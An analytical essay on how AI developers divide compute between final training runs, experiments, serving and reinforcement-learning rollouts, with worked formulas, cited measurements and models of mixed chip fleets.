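In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on the training runs behind their released models with their total spending on R&D compute. For OpenAI in 2024, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, they took R&D spending from stock market filings and estimated the cost of training the models released one quarter later.

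| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

These percentages are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's compute that went to final training runs falls to about 12%. Z.ai's filing leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. Still, no plausible correction would make final runs account for most of the compute at any of the three developers.

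A company behind the frontier can learn from others which methods work, so one would expect it to skip many experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's split fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu rightly treat three companies as too few to show whether the pattern holds in general.

If final runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they used about 5% of its total compute. Serving used about 50%, and experiments and internal inference used the other 45%. Nobody outside the company can split that 45% between the two with any confidence. The 5% also includes some inference, because Denain and Wu count post-training as part of final runs, and post-training involves generating rollouts.

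### Converting between operations and dollars

Public estimates of a training run are usually in FLOP, while company accounts are in dollars. Denain and Wu convert the FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The paper uses the peak speed of an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. It assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning it assumes lower utilisation, because so much of the work is generation. The range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

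Rearranging the formula turns spending into FLOP:

FLOP = (spending / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

At $2 per hour, $2 million buys a million chip-hours. If utilisation is near the middle of each range, a million chip-hours provides about 8 × 10²³ operations for pre-training, at 23% utilisation. For reinforcement learning, it provides 3.6 × 10²³ operations at 10% or 1.1 × 10²³ at 3%. The reinforcement learning estimate therefore differs by a factor of more than three depending on which of the two utilisation ranges is used.

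A share of FLOP can therefore be very different from a share of chip time. If reinforcement learning accounts for 10% of the operations in a final run, it would occupy the chips for about a fifth of the time if it ran at 10% utilisation, and nearly half the time at 3%. Experiments also tend to have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips sit idle between trials and some jobs fail. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of OpenAI's R&D operations than of its R&D spending.

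A forecaster who knows the size of the cluster can estimate a run's cost without estimating its FLOP. For one OpenAI run, Epoch AI estimated the cluster's size partly from satellite images and assumed a duration of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. But those two ranges alone make the highest cost estimate almost four times the lowest.

### The cheapest division between training and serving

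Another way to estimate the division is to use economic theory. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Ege Erdil, Epoch AI, 2024) starts from the observation that training and inference compute can substitute for each other. A developer can train a small model on more text than usual until it performs like a larger one, then serve it with less compute. Or it can use less compute for training and have a weaker model attempt each problem several times.

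Suppose that ten times the training compute, T, always gives customers the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, I. The product T × I then stays at some constant k, and the total cost is

T + I = T + k/T

Suppose quality stays the same as long as training compute T times inference compute I equals a constant k. Total compute is then T + k/T. Its derivative, 1 − k/T², is zero when T = √k, which makes I equal to √k as well, so the total is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts. For example, a developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each and deliver the same quality with 20 units instead of 101.

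Ten times the training compute need not cut inference compute by a factor of ten. If it cuts it by a factor of 10ᵃ, then Tᵃ × I is constant, and the same steps give T = a × I.

| a | Inference saved by ten times the training compute | Training share at the optimum | Inference share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a factor of 3.2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | a factor of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | a factor of 100 | 67% | 33% |

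For one side to be ten times the other, a would have to be 10 or 0.1. Villalobos and Atkinson, whose survey of techniques Erdil uses, found no technique with a value that extreme. Their rule of thumb is that each technique cuts compute by about a factor of ten on one side and raises it by somewhat more than a factor of ten on the other. Training a small model for longer can cut inference compute by up to a factor of 5 for about 16 times the training compute, which puts a at about 0.6. For repeated attempts, when checking the answers takes little compute, a is about 2. Both figures are averages over the range in which the technique works, and beyond that range a developer can't use it to trade any further. The survey dates from 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI has since described the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin, so the exchange rate for today's models is uncertain.

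The total compute a developer needs changes little near the split that minimizes it. When a equals 1, a developer that puts 75% of its compute on either side needs only about 15% more than the minimum, but one that puts 95% on either side needs more than twice the minimum. The theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that a developer puts nearly all its compute on one side, but hardly any reason to prefer an estimate of 50% to one of 35% or 65%.

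OpenAI's even split between R&D and serving in 2025 fits the theory only if experiments count as training. The theory compares the compute used to train a model with the compute used to serve it, and if final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, serving took about ten times as much as those runs. Counting experiments as training is reasonable, since they also make later models better or cheaper, but the survey's exchange rates don't measure their effect.

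A growing developer will also appear to spend too much on research, because it pays for the research before it serves the resulting model. Suppose each model costs as much to develop as to serve over its lifetime, research comes six months before serving, and spending grows fourfold per year. Spending then doubles every six months, so research takes two-thirds of the compute at any time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold per year. Growth alone could explain Anthropic's large R&D share, though the six-month delay is only an assumption.

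### Is two-thirds of AI compute inference?

Even if inference accounts for about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, as chip vendors and consultancies often claim, the share may be different for any particular developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. The rest includes recommendation systems and companies that run open models, which may divide their compute differently from OpenAI. If the five had 40% of the world's compute and used half of it for inference, everyone else would have to use 78% of theirs for inference to bring the world average to two-thirds.

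The claim also depends on what counts as inference. If it means only serving customers, two-thirds is too high, since the share was about half for OpenAI in 2025 and about a third for Anthropic in early 2026. If it also includes internal inference, two-thirds would be right for OpenAI if generation made up a third of its R&D compute, and for Anthropic if it made up half. Both are possible, but the figure would then be a poor measure of the size of either company's customer business.

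Two estimates of how the same fleet divides its compute can also differ and both be right if one counts chip-hours and the other counts FLOP. For example, if inference occupies two-thirds of the fleet's time at 10% utilisation and training occupies the rest at 23%, inference accounts for only 47% of the FLOP.

### Token demand, supply and what remains for research

Scarce capacity limits how developers can divide their compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the world's capacity to supply tokens grows three- to fourfold per year, while demand grows about tenfold. At those rates, developers with half of their serving capacity idle would have no spare capacity left in about eight months. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that supply and demand are hard to compare directly. Tokens from a small model need much less hardware than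 tokens from a large one, so a shift between the two would change the balance of supply and demand. Usage also can't exceed supply, so tenfold growth can't continue for long unless supply grows faster.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage had begun by the spring of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. In May, Epoch AI estimated that chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds the available compute. When the company runs short, it buys extra capacity on short-term contracts, usually at a higher price.

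Serving and research compete for these chips. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion serving them, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. Moving chips from research to serving would probably have raised its revenue immediately, even if the additional customers had paid less than average. Anthropic still kept about two-thirds of its compute for R&D, so it presumably expects that research to be worth more than the revenue it gave up.

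A lead in total compute can grow or shrink when measured in R&D compute, depending on how much each company uses to serve customers. Suppose a leader has 2 million H100-equivalents and its rival has 1 million, and the rival uses 600,000 of them to serve customers. If the leader also uses 600,000 for customers, it has 1.4 million left for R&D and the rival has 400,000, so a twofold lead in total compute becomes a 3.5-fold lead in R&D compute. If the leader uses 1.2 million for customers, its R&D lead is twofold. If it uses 1.6 million, both companies have 400,000 left for R&D and the leader has no advantage.

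## Estimating how much of reinforcement learning is inference

Developers of frontier models don't publish how much of their reinforcement learning time is spent on generation, but researchers working with open models have measured the share. Their figures range from about half to more than 95%, so a forecaster needs to know what affects the share before using any of them.

### One training step

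*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a run that trained a 235-billion-parameter model on coding tasks. The run used 192 chips as generators, which ran the model, and 64 as the trainer, which updated it. In each step, the generators produced 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in all.

In a rollout of a coding task, the model writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer where code can run safely) executes it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. When the model finishes, the sandbox tests its code, and the score depends on how many tests pass.

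The usual method in open systems, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout's score with the average for the same problem. The trainer makes tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and tokens in below-average rollouts less likely. If all 16 rollouts have the same score, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The trainer then sends the new parameters to the generators, and the next step begins.

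### From operations to chip time

Let N be the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N: 2N to run the model forward, and about 4N to work backwards through it and find how each parameter should change. If the trainer uses every generated token exactly once, generation's share of the operations is

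2N / (2N + 6N) = 25%

This estimate leaves out attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer, and the prefill of problems and tool results. In many systems the trainer also recomputes the probability of every token before the update. That adds another 2N and lowers generation's share to 20%.

By this count reinforcement learning is mostly training. Chip time gives a different answer, because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Let u be the utilisation during generation, v the utilisation during the update, and k the number of times that the trainer uses the average generated token. Then

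generation's share of chip time = (2/u) / (2/u + 6k/v)

If generation runs at 5% utilisation, the update runs at 40%, and the trainer uses every token once, generation takes 40 units of chip time and the update takes 15, so generation's share is 73%. If the developer keeps only one rollout in four, the update takes 3.75 units and generation's share rises to 91%. The table holds the update's utilisation at 40% and varies generation's utilisation and the fraction of rollouts kept.

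| Utilisation in generation | One rollout in four kept | Every rollout used once | Every rollout used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| 5% | 91% | 73% | 57% |
| 10% | 84% | 57% | 40% |
| 20% | 73% | 40% | 25% |

Both 5% and 40% are assumptions. The 5% is plausible for long rollouts, because the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier H100 and H20 comparison would achieve a utilisation of about 4% on a single H100 with 32,000 tokens per user, and about 18% with 8,000. The 40% may be too high. Chen and colleagues measured a utilisation of 10.5% for their trainer, which would reduce generation's share if nothing else changed. But their 192 generators could not keep up with the 64 trainer chips, so generation must have been far less efficient than the update there too.

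The value of k varies a great deal between runs. In the 235-billion-parameter run, the generators started more rollouts than the trainer needed and stopped when enough had finished, and the developers discarded 60% of those started. In another run, 55% of the problems were too easy for the open model GLM-5. It solved them in every attempt, so it learned nothing from those rollouts.

Developers can also raise k above one by training on the same rollout more than once. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) mixes recent rollouts with new ones and reports up to 2.06 times the training throughput of other systems, with similar or better final models. Reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts slowed learning and produced a worse model, so the result depends on carefully selecting which rollouts to reuse.

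If utilisation is 5% when generating rollouts and 40% when training, as assumed above, utilisation for reinforcement learning as a whole is about 15% if the trainer uses every rollout once and 8% if it uses one in four. Both figures fall within the 5% to 20% range that Denain and Wu assumed when they converted operations into dollars. A forecaster who knows that a developer discards most of its rollouts should use the lower half of that range.

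### What researchers have measured

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest shares, for models with 32 billion parameters. Training was synchronous, so the update could not start until every rollout in the batch had finished. With responses limited to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%.

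Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *APRIL* that rollouts take over 90% of the time. They took this number from an earlier paper on the OpenRLHF software, so the figure adds little to a forecaster's evidence. Tian and colleagues also took their figure of around 80% from another source.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 methods in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and found much lower shares in their own synchronous tests. Rollouts took 49% of the time on a workload modelled on production traffic and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

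Response length probably explains most of the difference. Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower figures to the shorter responses in their data. They also measured only the first 60 training steps, and responses tend to grow during training. In He and colleagues' mathematics run, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. Longer responses mean larger caches and smaller batches, which slow generation much more than they slow the update.

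Synchronisation inflates generation's share of the total time, because chips that have finished their rollouts and are waiting for others still count as being in the rollout phase. He and colleagues found that chips in such systems sat idle for more than 46% of the time. If this applies to the mathematics run and all the waiting happened during rollouts, generation kept the chips busy for at most 45% of the time and the other stages for 9%. Generation's share of the busy time was then at most about 83%, compared with 91% of the total time.

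The runs by Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they used separate chips for generating rollouts and for training. In the 235-billion-parameter run, the trainer spent 30% of the time waiting for rollouts. If the generators were always busy, they accounted for 81% of the chip time in use. In the GLM-5 run, which had 128 chips on each side, the trainer waited 74% of the time, so the same assumption gives the generators a 79% share. The two runs differed in model, task and number of chips, so their agreement may be partly luck.

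The type of chip matters as much as the task. With the same 30-billion-parameter model and 32,000 tokens per user, an H100 would need 1.39 milliseconds to generate a token and 0.46 to train on it, so generation would take 75% of its time. An H20, which has more memory bandwidth but can do much less arithmetic per second, would need 0.75 and 3.04 milliseconds, so generation would take only 20%. Both estimates assume 40% utilisation for the update. They are idealised because they use the rated memory bandwidth, but they show that a share measured on one chip can be badly wrong for another.

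A larger model can raise or lower generation's share. It leaves less memory for caches on the same chips, which keeps batches small, but it usually does more arithmetic for each byte of cache it reads. Mixture-of-experts models raise generation's share because memory bandwidth limits their decoding even more.

For reinforcement learning on long reasoning and coding tasks, run on general-purpose chips, a reasonable central estimate is that generating rollouts takes 80% of chip time, and a reasonable low estimate is 50%. These shares don't apply to the rest of a developer's research. If reinforcement learning took half of a developer's R&D compute, the central estimate would put rollouts at 40% of all R&D compute, before counting inference for synthetic data or coding agents.

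### More rollouts per problem

A developer with more chips can train for more steps, use more problems in each step, or generate more rollouts for each problem. The total number of rollouts is the product of these three numbers. *IsoCompute Playbook*, by Cheng, Xie and colleagues, tests which combination gives the best model for a given number of rollouts, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics.

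In these experiments, the best number of rollouts per problem grew with the compute budget, slowly at first, then faster, and then levelled off. Extra rollouts made the model more consistent on easy problems, which it could already solve, and helped it find rare correct solutions to hard ones. The number of problems per step mattered little unless it was extremely small or large.

This result favours developers with a lot of inference capacity. Training steps must happen one after another, but the rollouts for a problem can all run at once, so a developer with more chips can add rollouts without making the run take longer. The benefit stops where the curve levels off, and it levels off earlier for small problem sets and for very hard problems, which need many successive updates. The experiments used small models and fully fresh rollouts, so the point at which a frontier model would stop benefiting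 is unknown.

Generating more rollouts raises generation's share of the work only if the developer trains on just a selection of them. Developers normally train on the additional rollouts too, so the training work grows along with the generation work.

### Using two kinds of chip in one job

Generation and the update place such different demands on hardware that a developer can gain a lot by giving each job to the chips that suit it. At the speeds calculated above, a fleet of 100 H100s and 164 H20s would generate and train on about 98,000 tokens per second if every chip did both jobs. If the H20s did all the generation and the H100s all the updates, the fleet would handle about 220,000, more than twice as many. The real gain would be smaller because the two groups would sometimes have to wait for each other.

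Synchronous training would waste most of this advantage, because the H20s would stand idle during each update and the H100s during each batch of rollouts. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the generators continue while the trainer works. In PipelineRL, a widely copied design, the trainer can send new parameters to the generators mid-rollout, so a rollout can start with an older version of the model and finish with a newer one.

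The trainer therefore learns from rollouts that are somewhat out of date, or stale. A stale rollout shows what an earlier version of the model would have done, and pushing the current version towards or away from it can do harm. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) tested an extreme case with a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) learning number puzzles. The model solved 8.2% of the test problems before training and 46.5% after 40 steps with fresh rollouts. When the generator kept the original parameters for all 40 steps, the model ended at 0.2%. The best correction raised that to 32.0%, so corrections can prevent a collapse without removing all the harm from stale rollouts.

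Mild staleness seems to be harmless. Zhou and colleagues resumed unfinished rollouts in later steps, so older versions of the model had written about 40% of the tokens in a typical batch, though no rollout involved more than five versions. Final accuracy was on average about two percentage points higher than with fresh rollouts. Developers usually limit staleness and discard rollouts that exceed the limit. Many systems allow only one step, while Chen and colleagues allowed 16.

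A limit on staleness also restricts how much the two groups of chips can differ in speed. If the generators are always twice as fast as the trainer, unused rollouts pile up until they reach the limit, and after that the excess is wasted. Asynchrony can smooth out temporary differences in speed, but the developer still has to match the average speeds. Once they match, adding inference chips helps only if the developer becomes more selective about which rollouts it trains on.

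### Sending the new parameters

The generators need new parameters after every step or every few steps. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full copy is one terabyte in an 8-bit format, which developers often use for generation, and two terabytes in a 16-bit format. The time to send it is

time = parameters × bytes per parameter / link speed

In one test system, described below, machines in the same cluster communicate at up to 1,600 gigabits (200 gigabytes) per second, so sending the one-terabyte 8-bit copy takes about 5 seconds. The link between clusters carries only 20 gigabits (2.5 gigabytes) per second, so the same copy takes 400 seconds. A 16-bit copy takes twice as long. A training step in the 235-billion-parameter run took about 260 seconds. If a step with the larger model took as long, the 8-bit copy would take about one and a half steps to arrive between clusters. Many asynchronous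 systems could tolerate this delay, since the generators can keep working during the transfer.

Developers can reduce the delay by sending only the parameters that have changed. Reinforcement learning makes very small adjustments, and most of them disappear when the trainer rounds the parameters to 16 bits. Fireworks AI, a company that sells hosted reinforcement learning, reports that an average of 20.3 gibibytes, or 2%, of a 1,024-gibibyte (about 1.1-terabyte) checkpoint changed between updates. Sending that much data takes about 9 seconds on the slow link. The company also sends a full copy from time to time, so total traffic over 50 steps fell by about 94% rather than 98%.

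Fireworks AI has an interest in showing that customers don't need one giant data centre. However, Gholipour and colleagues list a separate method that also relies on fewer than 2% of the weights changing per step. Fireworks AI also supported the training of Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, and quotes a Cursor employee who said the run used three or four clusters around the world.

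Sending rollouts back for training takes very little network capacity. At eight bytes per token, enough for the token and its probability, 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens come to about 130 megabytes. Rollouts can therefore run in distant data centres much more easily than pre-training can.

### Placing rollouts on mixed accelerators

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, divided the rollouts among three types of chip. Their system, CadenceRL, used the Nvidia H800 and two chips from Chinese companies: Huawei's Ascend A910X and Iluvatar's BI-V150. They kept the updates on H800s.

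| | BI-V150 | A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic, TFLOP/s | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 32 | 64 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 0.80 | 1.94 | 3.35 |
| Cost per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly cost | 436 | 467 | 495 |
| Terabytes per second per dollar of hourly cost | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The last two rows, calculated from the others, show why the cheaper chips are attractive for rollouts. All three chips provide similar arithmetic throughput per dollar, but the BI-V150 provides about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800.

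Rollouts are hard to assign to chips because the workload changes as they run. A chip may start with many short rollouts, which it can decode efficiently in one large batch. As the short ones finish, the chip is left with a few long ones that have large caches, and its total output falls. Nobody knows in advance which rollouts will be long, so a fixed assignment soon becomes inefficient.

CadenceRL moves unfinished rollouts between chips. When a chip runs short of memory for caches, the scheduler removes its longest rollout and fills the space with shorter ones, which keeps the batch large. The removed rollout waits until another chip has room. Once the limit on staleness prevents new rollouts from starting, the scheduler gathers the remaining long ones on the chips that handle them best, mainly the H800s. The other chips can then load newer parameters and start new rollouts. A rollout keeps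 its cache when it moves within a cluster, but only its text moves between clusters, so the new chip has to rebuild the cache.

In mixed pools, CadenceRL produced up to 48% more tokens per second than the best competing scheduler. It also reduced by up to 64% the time within which 95% of rollouts finished. Adding H800s mainly made long rollouts finish sooner, and adding cheaper chips mainly increased total output. The pool with only A910Xs and BI-V150s generated the most tokens per dollar.

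These results show that one job can use chips from several makers for its rollouts. They don't show how well this would work for frontier models, because the mixed-pool tests used only Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its 16-bit weights take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on two of the smallest chips, whereas a trillion-parameter model would need large groups of well-connected chips of each type.

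Developers can also find rollout capacity elsewhere. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues includes two examples. RLBoost uses cheap cloud chips that the owner can take back at any moment, and it raised throughput by a factor of 1.5 to 2. ROSE borrows chips used for serving customers when demand is low. If this works at scale, developers could use part of their serving fleet for training during quiet hours.

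### Long rollouts and slow environments

A few long rollouts can hold up an entire batch. When Zhou and colleagues generated answers to three sets of mathematics problems, more than half ended within a few thousand tokens, but some ran close to the limit of 32,768. In the run that He and colleagues monitored, the first chip to finish its rollouts then sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

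Zhou and colleagues propose a method that starts 512 rollouts when the trainer needs 256, pauses the rest when 256 have finished, and resumes them in the next step. It generated 22.5% more tokens per second on average, with gains from about 9% to almost 50% depending on the algorithm and the problems. Discarding the unfinished rollouts would be simpler, but it wastes computation and can bias training towards problems with short answers.

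He et al. also saved time by using a model's previous answer to a problem as the guess in speculative decoding. Training usually repeats each problem many times, and 75% to 95% of the tokens in a new answer match parts of the previous one. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast. Like other speculative decoding, the method helps the H100 more than the H20, which narrows the advantage of hardware suited to inference.

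No AI chip can make up for a slow environment. In another run, Chen and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous rollouts to 960, and some sandboxes failed to start while others took an hour. They cut the number to 96, which left the generators underused. The sandbox problems came from a limit on their account with the provider, so the episode is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. But it does show that rollout capacity also depends on ordinary processors and on software that starts and repairs thousands of sandboxes.

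Demand on environments can also grow during training. In the GLM-5 run, tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51. Each call makes the generator wait and then read more text, which shifts some of its work from decode to prefill.

Pausing a coding task creates another problem. The sandbox has to keep the half-edited files until the rollout resumes, and a newer version of the model then has to continue work that it might have started differently. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate in one of their runs, though they did not test it separately.

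### When generator and trainer disagree

Generators and trainers normally run different software, each optimised for its own job, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their parameters are identical. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which differs between programs and even between batch sizes. The training calculation then assumes that the rollouts came from the trainer's version of the model, when they came from a slightly different one.

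The difference between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities is tiny for most tokens but large for a few. *LongCat-Next*, a 2026 paper on a model that handles text, images and sound, reports that some tokens had a probability above 40% in the generator and only about 1% in the trainer. Typical differences in the same text were around 0.1 percentage points. One such outlier token was often enough to start a collapse, and filtering out these tokens prevented it.

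*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the disagreement alone can ruin a run. The researchers built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard generator, changing nothing else. With vLLM, the average training score started falling after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on a separate mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training kept improving, and the two scores reached 0.753 and 0.534.

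They also tested GRPO with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The update in GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the generator wrote it. When the trainer recomputed the old probability, the comparison used a number the generator never used, and the score eventually fell almost to zero. If the trainer takes the old probability from the generator's records, the comparison is correct, but an update that improves the trainer's version of the model may not improve the generator's. In a short test of this second method, 17% of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction. The score fell to about 0.4, compared with about 0.93 for VeXact.

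Developers can eliminate the mismatch between the generator and the trainer by running the same calculations in the same order on both. This slows generation, although newer software has reduced the slowdown. They can also reduce the mismatch by using a 16-bit format that rounds less coarsely. For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can reuse the generator's record of which experts handled each token.

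The alternative is to correct for the disagreement afterwards. The trainer multiplies each token's influence by the ratio of the probability it gives that token to the probability the generator gave it. It caps that ratio and discards rollouts in which the total disagreement is too large. In the GRPO test, the results with this combination stayed close to those with VeXact. But it discards some useful rollouts, and the researchers needed VeXact to judge which limits worked. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that the ratio adjusts for the choice of each token given the text before it, but not for how likely that earlier text was.

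Asynchronous training adds staleness to the numerical disagreement, and a correction that works for one can fail for the other. In the number-puzzle experiment, Li and colleagues also tried an 8-bit generator with fresh parameters. Without a correction, the trained model solved 26.4% of test problems. A method called score centring, which subtracts the mismatch's average effect from each update, restored the full 46.5%. With the stale generator, the same method reached only 12.2%. The numerical error stays about the same size throughout training, but staleness can get worse with each step, because a bad update moves the trainer further from the generator and makes the next update worse. The most reliable remedy for staleness is therefore to send the generator new parameters before the gap becomes too large.

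Using different chips for generation and training makes exact agreement harder. VeXact works by running the same code for both, and was tested on H100s. Chips from different makers need different low-level code, so a developer that combines them will usually have to rely on corrections. The CadenceRL experiments don't show whether that is safe. Training quality was the same for all the schedulers, but the comparison lasted only 30 iterations, and the collapse with vLLM began after 280. The comparison also probably ran on H800s alone, because it included a scheduler that the researchers had excluded from their mixed pools.

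## Testing whether the mix of chips is a limit

Inference-suited chips can generate rollouts, which can take most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. A developer with many of these chips may therefore be able to use them all for its next AI model, or it may have more than it has inference work for. A simple model with two pools of chips helps distinguish these cases. Its inputs are invented, but a forecaster can replace most of them with real figures.

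### Two pools of chips

General chips do both training and inference at a rate of 1. Inference-suited chips do inference at a rate of 1 and training at a lower rate, e. Here, unlike earlier, g is the inference-suited share of the fleet, and s is the inference share of the work the developer wants done, measured by the time it would take on general chips. The developer needs training and inference in that proportion because updates require rollouts, which are of little use unless they feed into updates.

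Let X be the fleet's output compared with an equally large fleet of general chips. The work then consists of sX units of inference and (1 − s)X units of training. The best plan gives inference to the inference-suited chips first. If s is at least g, there is enough inference to keep them all busy, the general chips do the rest, and nothing is lost. If s is below g, some inference-suited chips have to train, at the rate e:

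(1 − s)X = (1 − g) + e(g − sX)

Solving for X gives

X = (1 − g(1 − e)) / (1 − s(1 − e))

If 60% of the fleet is suited to inference, 30% of the work is inference, and e is 0.2, output is 0.52 / 0.76, or about 68%. The loss disappears if inference rises to 60% of the work.

Reinforcement learning could cause that rise. If serving uses 30% of the compute and the rest involves no generation, s is 0.3. If reinforcement learning then comes to use 54% of the rest, and rollouts are 80% of its chip time, s becomes 0.6. If rollouts are only 50% of its chip time, reinforcement learning would have to use 86% of the rest for s to reach 0.6. The table shows the output of the same fleet for other values of s and e.

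| Inference share of the work, s | e = 0 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 52% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 47% | 59% | 76% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| 0.45 | 73% | 81% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.6 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The invented leader from the introduction had 100 general units and 400 that could only run finished models, while its rival had 100 general units. If the 400 can also generate rollouts, g is 0.8 and e is zero. The leader's fivefold lead in total compute then becomes an effective lead of 1.4 times when inference is 30% of the work, 2.5 times at 60%, and the full 5 times at 80%.

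### Estimating e

*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost per token of generation and of training when running reinforcement learning on Nvidia's H800 and H20. Dividing each chip's hourly rental price by its cost per token gives its speed. By this calculation, the H20 generates about 95% as fast as the H800 but trains only 11% as fast. The ratios are almost the same for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. If the H800 counts as the general chip, e for the H20 is 0.11 / 0.95, or about 0.12.

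Replacing one H800 in training would take seven H20s judging by peak arithmetic speed alone, but nine judging by measured costs. Some of the difference may come from coordinating the chips, since Yan and colleagues found that training scaled poorly across large numbers of H20s.

When nobody has measured e for a chip, a forecaster can estimate it by dividing the chip's peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth, both relative to the general chip. For the H20 this gives 0.13, close to the measured value. For the two Chinese chips in the CadenceRL experiments, it gives 0.55 (Huawei's A910X) and 0.41 (Iluvatar's BI-V150). The BI-V150 figure is probably too high for large training runs, because the estimate ignores the links between chips. According to Li and colleagues, BI-V150s pass data to each other at 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the H800.

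### A fleet short of inference chips

A developer can also have too many chips that train well and generate slowly. Let h be the training-suited share of the fleet and f the rate at which those chips do inference. If training's share of the work, 1 − s, is at least h, nothing is lost. Otherwise

X = (1 − h(1 − f)) / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − f))

For example, if 70% of the fleet is training-suited, f is 0.5, and 80% of the work is inference, output is 72%. This shortage of inference-suited chips becomes more likely as reinforcement learning and agents raise s, the inference share of the work.

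Whether a chip counts as training-suited depends on whether the comparison is per chip or per dollar. One H800 is slightly better than one H20, even at generating tokens. But the H20 generates about 2.7 times as many tokens for the same money, so a developer with a fixed budget and only H800s is short of cheap inference.

Yan and colleagues tested this by comparing three fleets that each cost roughly $165 to $170 per hour: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each. The mixed fleet, which used the H20s for generation and the H800s for updates, finished the same training at least 1.49 times as fast as the single-type fleets, and in one case 2.67 times as fast. Based on the costs per token, it should be about 1.46 times as fast as the H800 fleet. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence because the costs come from the same paper.

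Extra inference chips relieve this shortage only until training becomes the limit. In *RLAX*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Apple's system for reinforcement learning on Google's TPUs, which uses separate groups of chips for generation and training. They kept the trainer at 512 processor cores and increased the generating group from 128 cores to 1,024. Generation became eight times as fast, but each training step became only 3.6 times as fast, because by then the generators were waiting for the trainer.

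If generation and updates overlapped perfectly, about 460 cores would have been enough for generation to keep up, so the 1,024 assigned to it would have been idle more than half the time. In the model, g was two-thirds, s was 47%, and e was zero because the generators never helped with training. The formula puts output at 63% of what the same 1,536 cores could have produced in the right proportions. All the cores were of the same type, so the loss came from the fixed assignment, and Apple could have avoided it by reassigning some generators to training.

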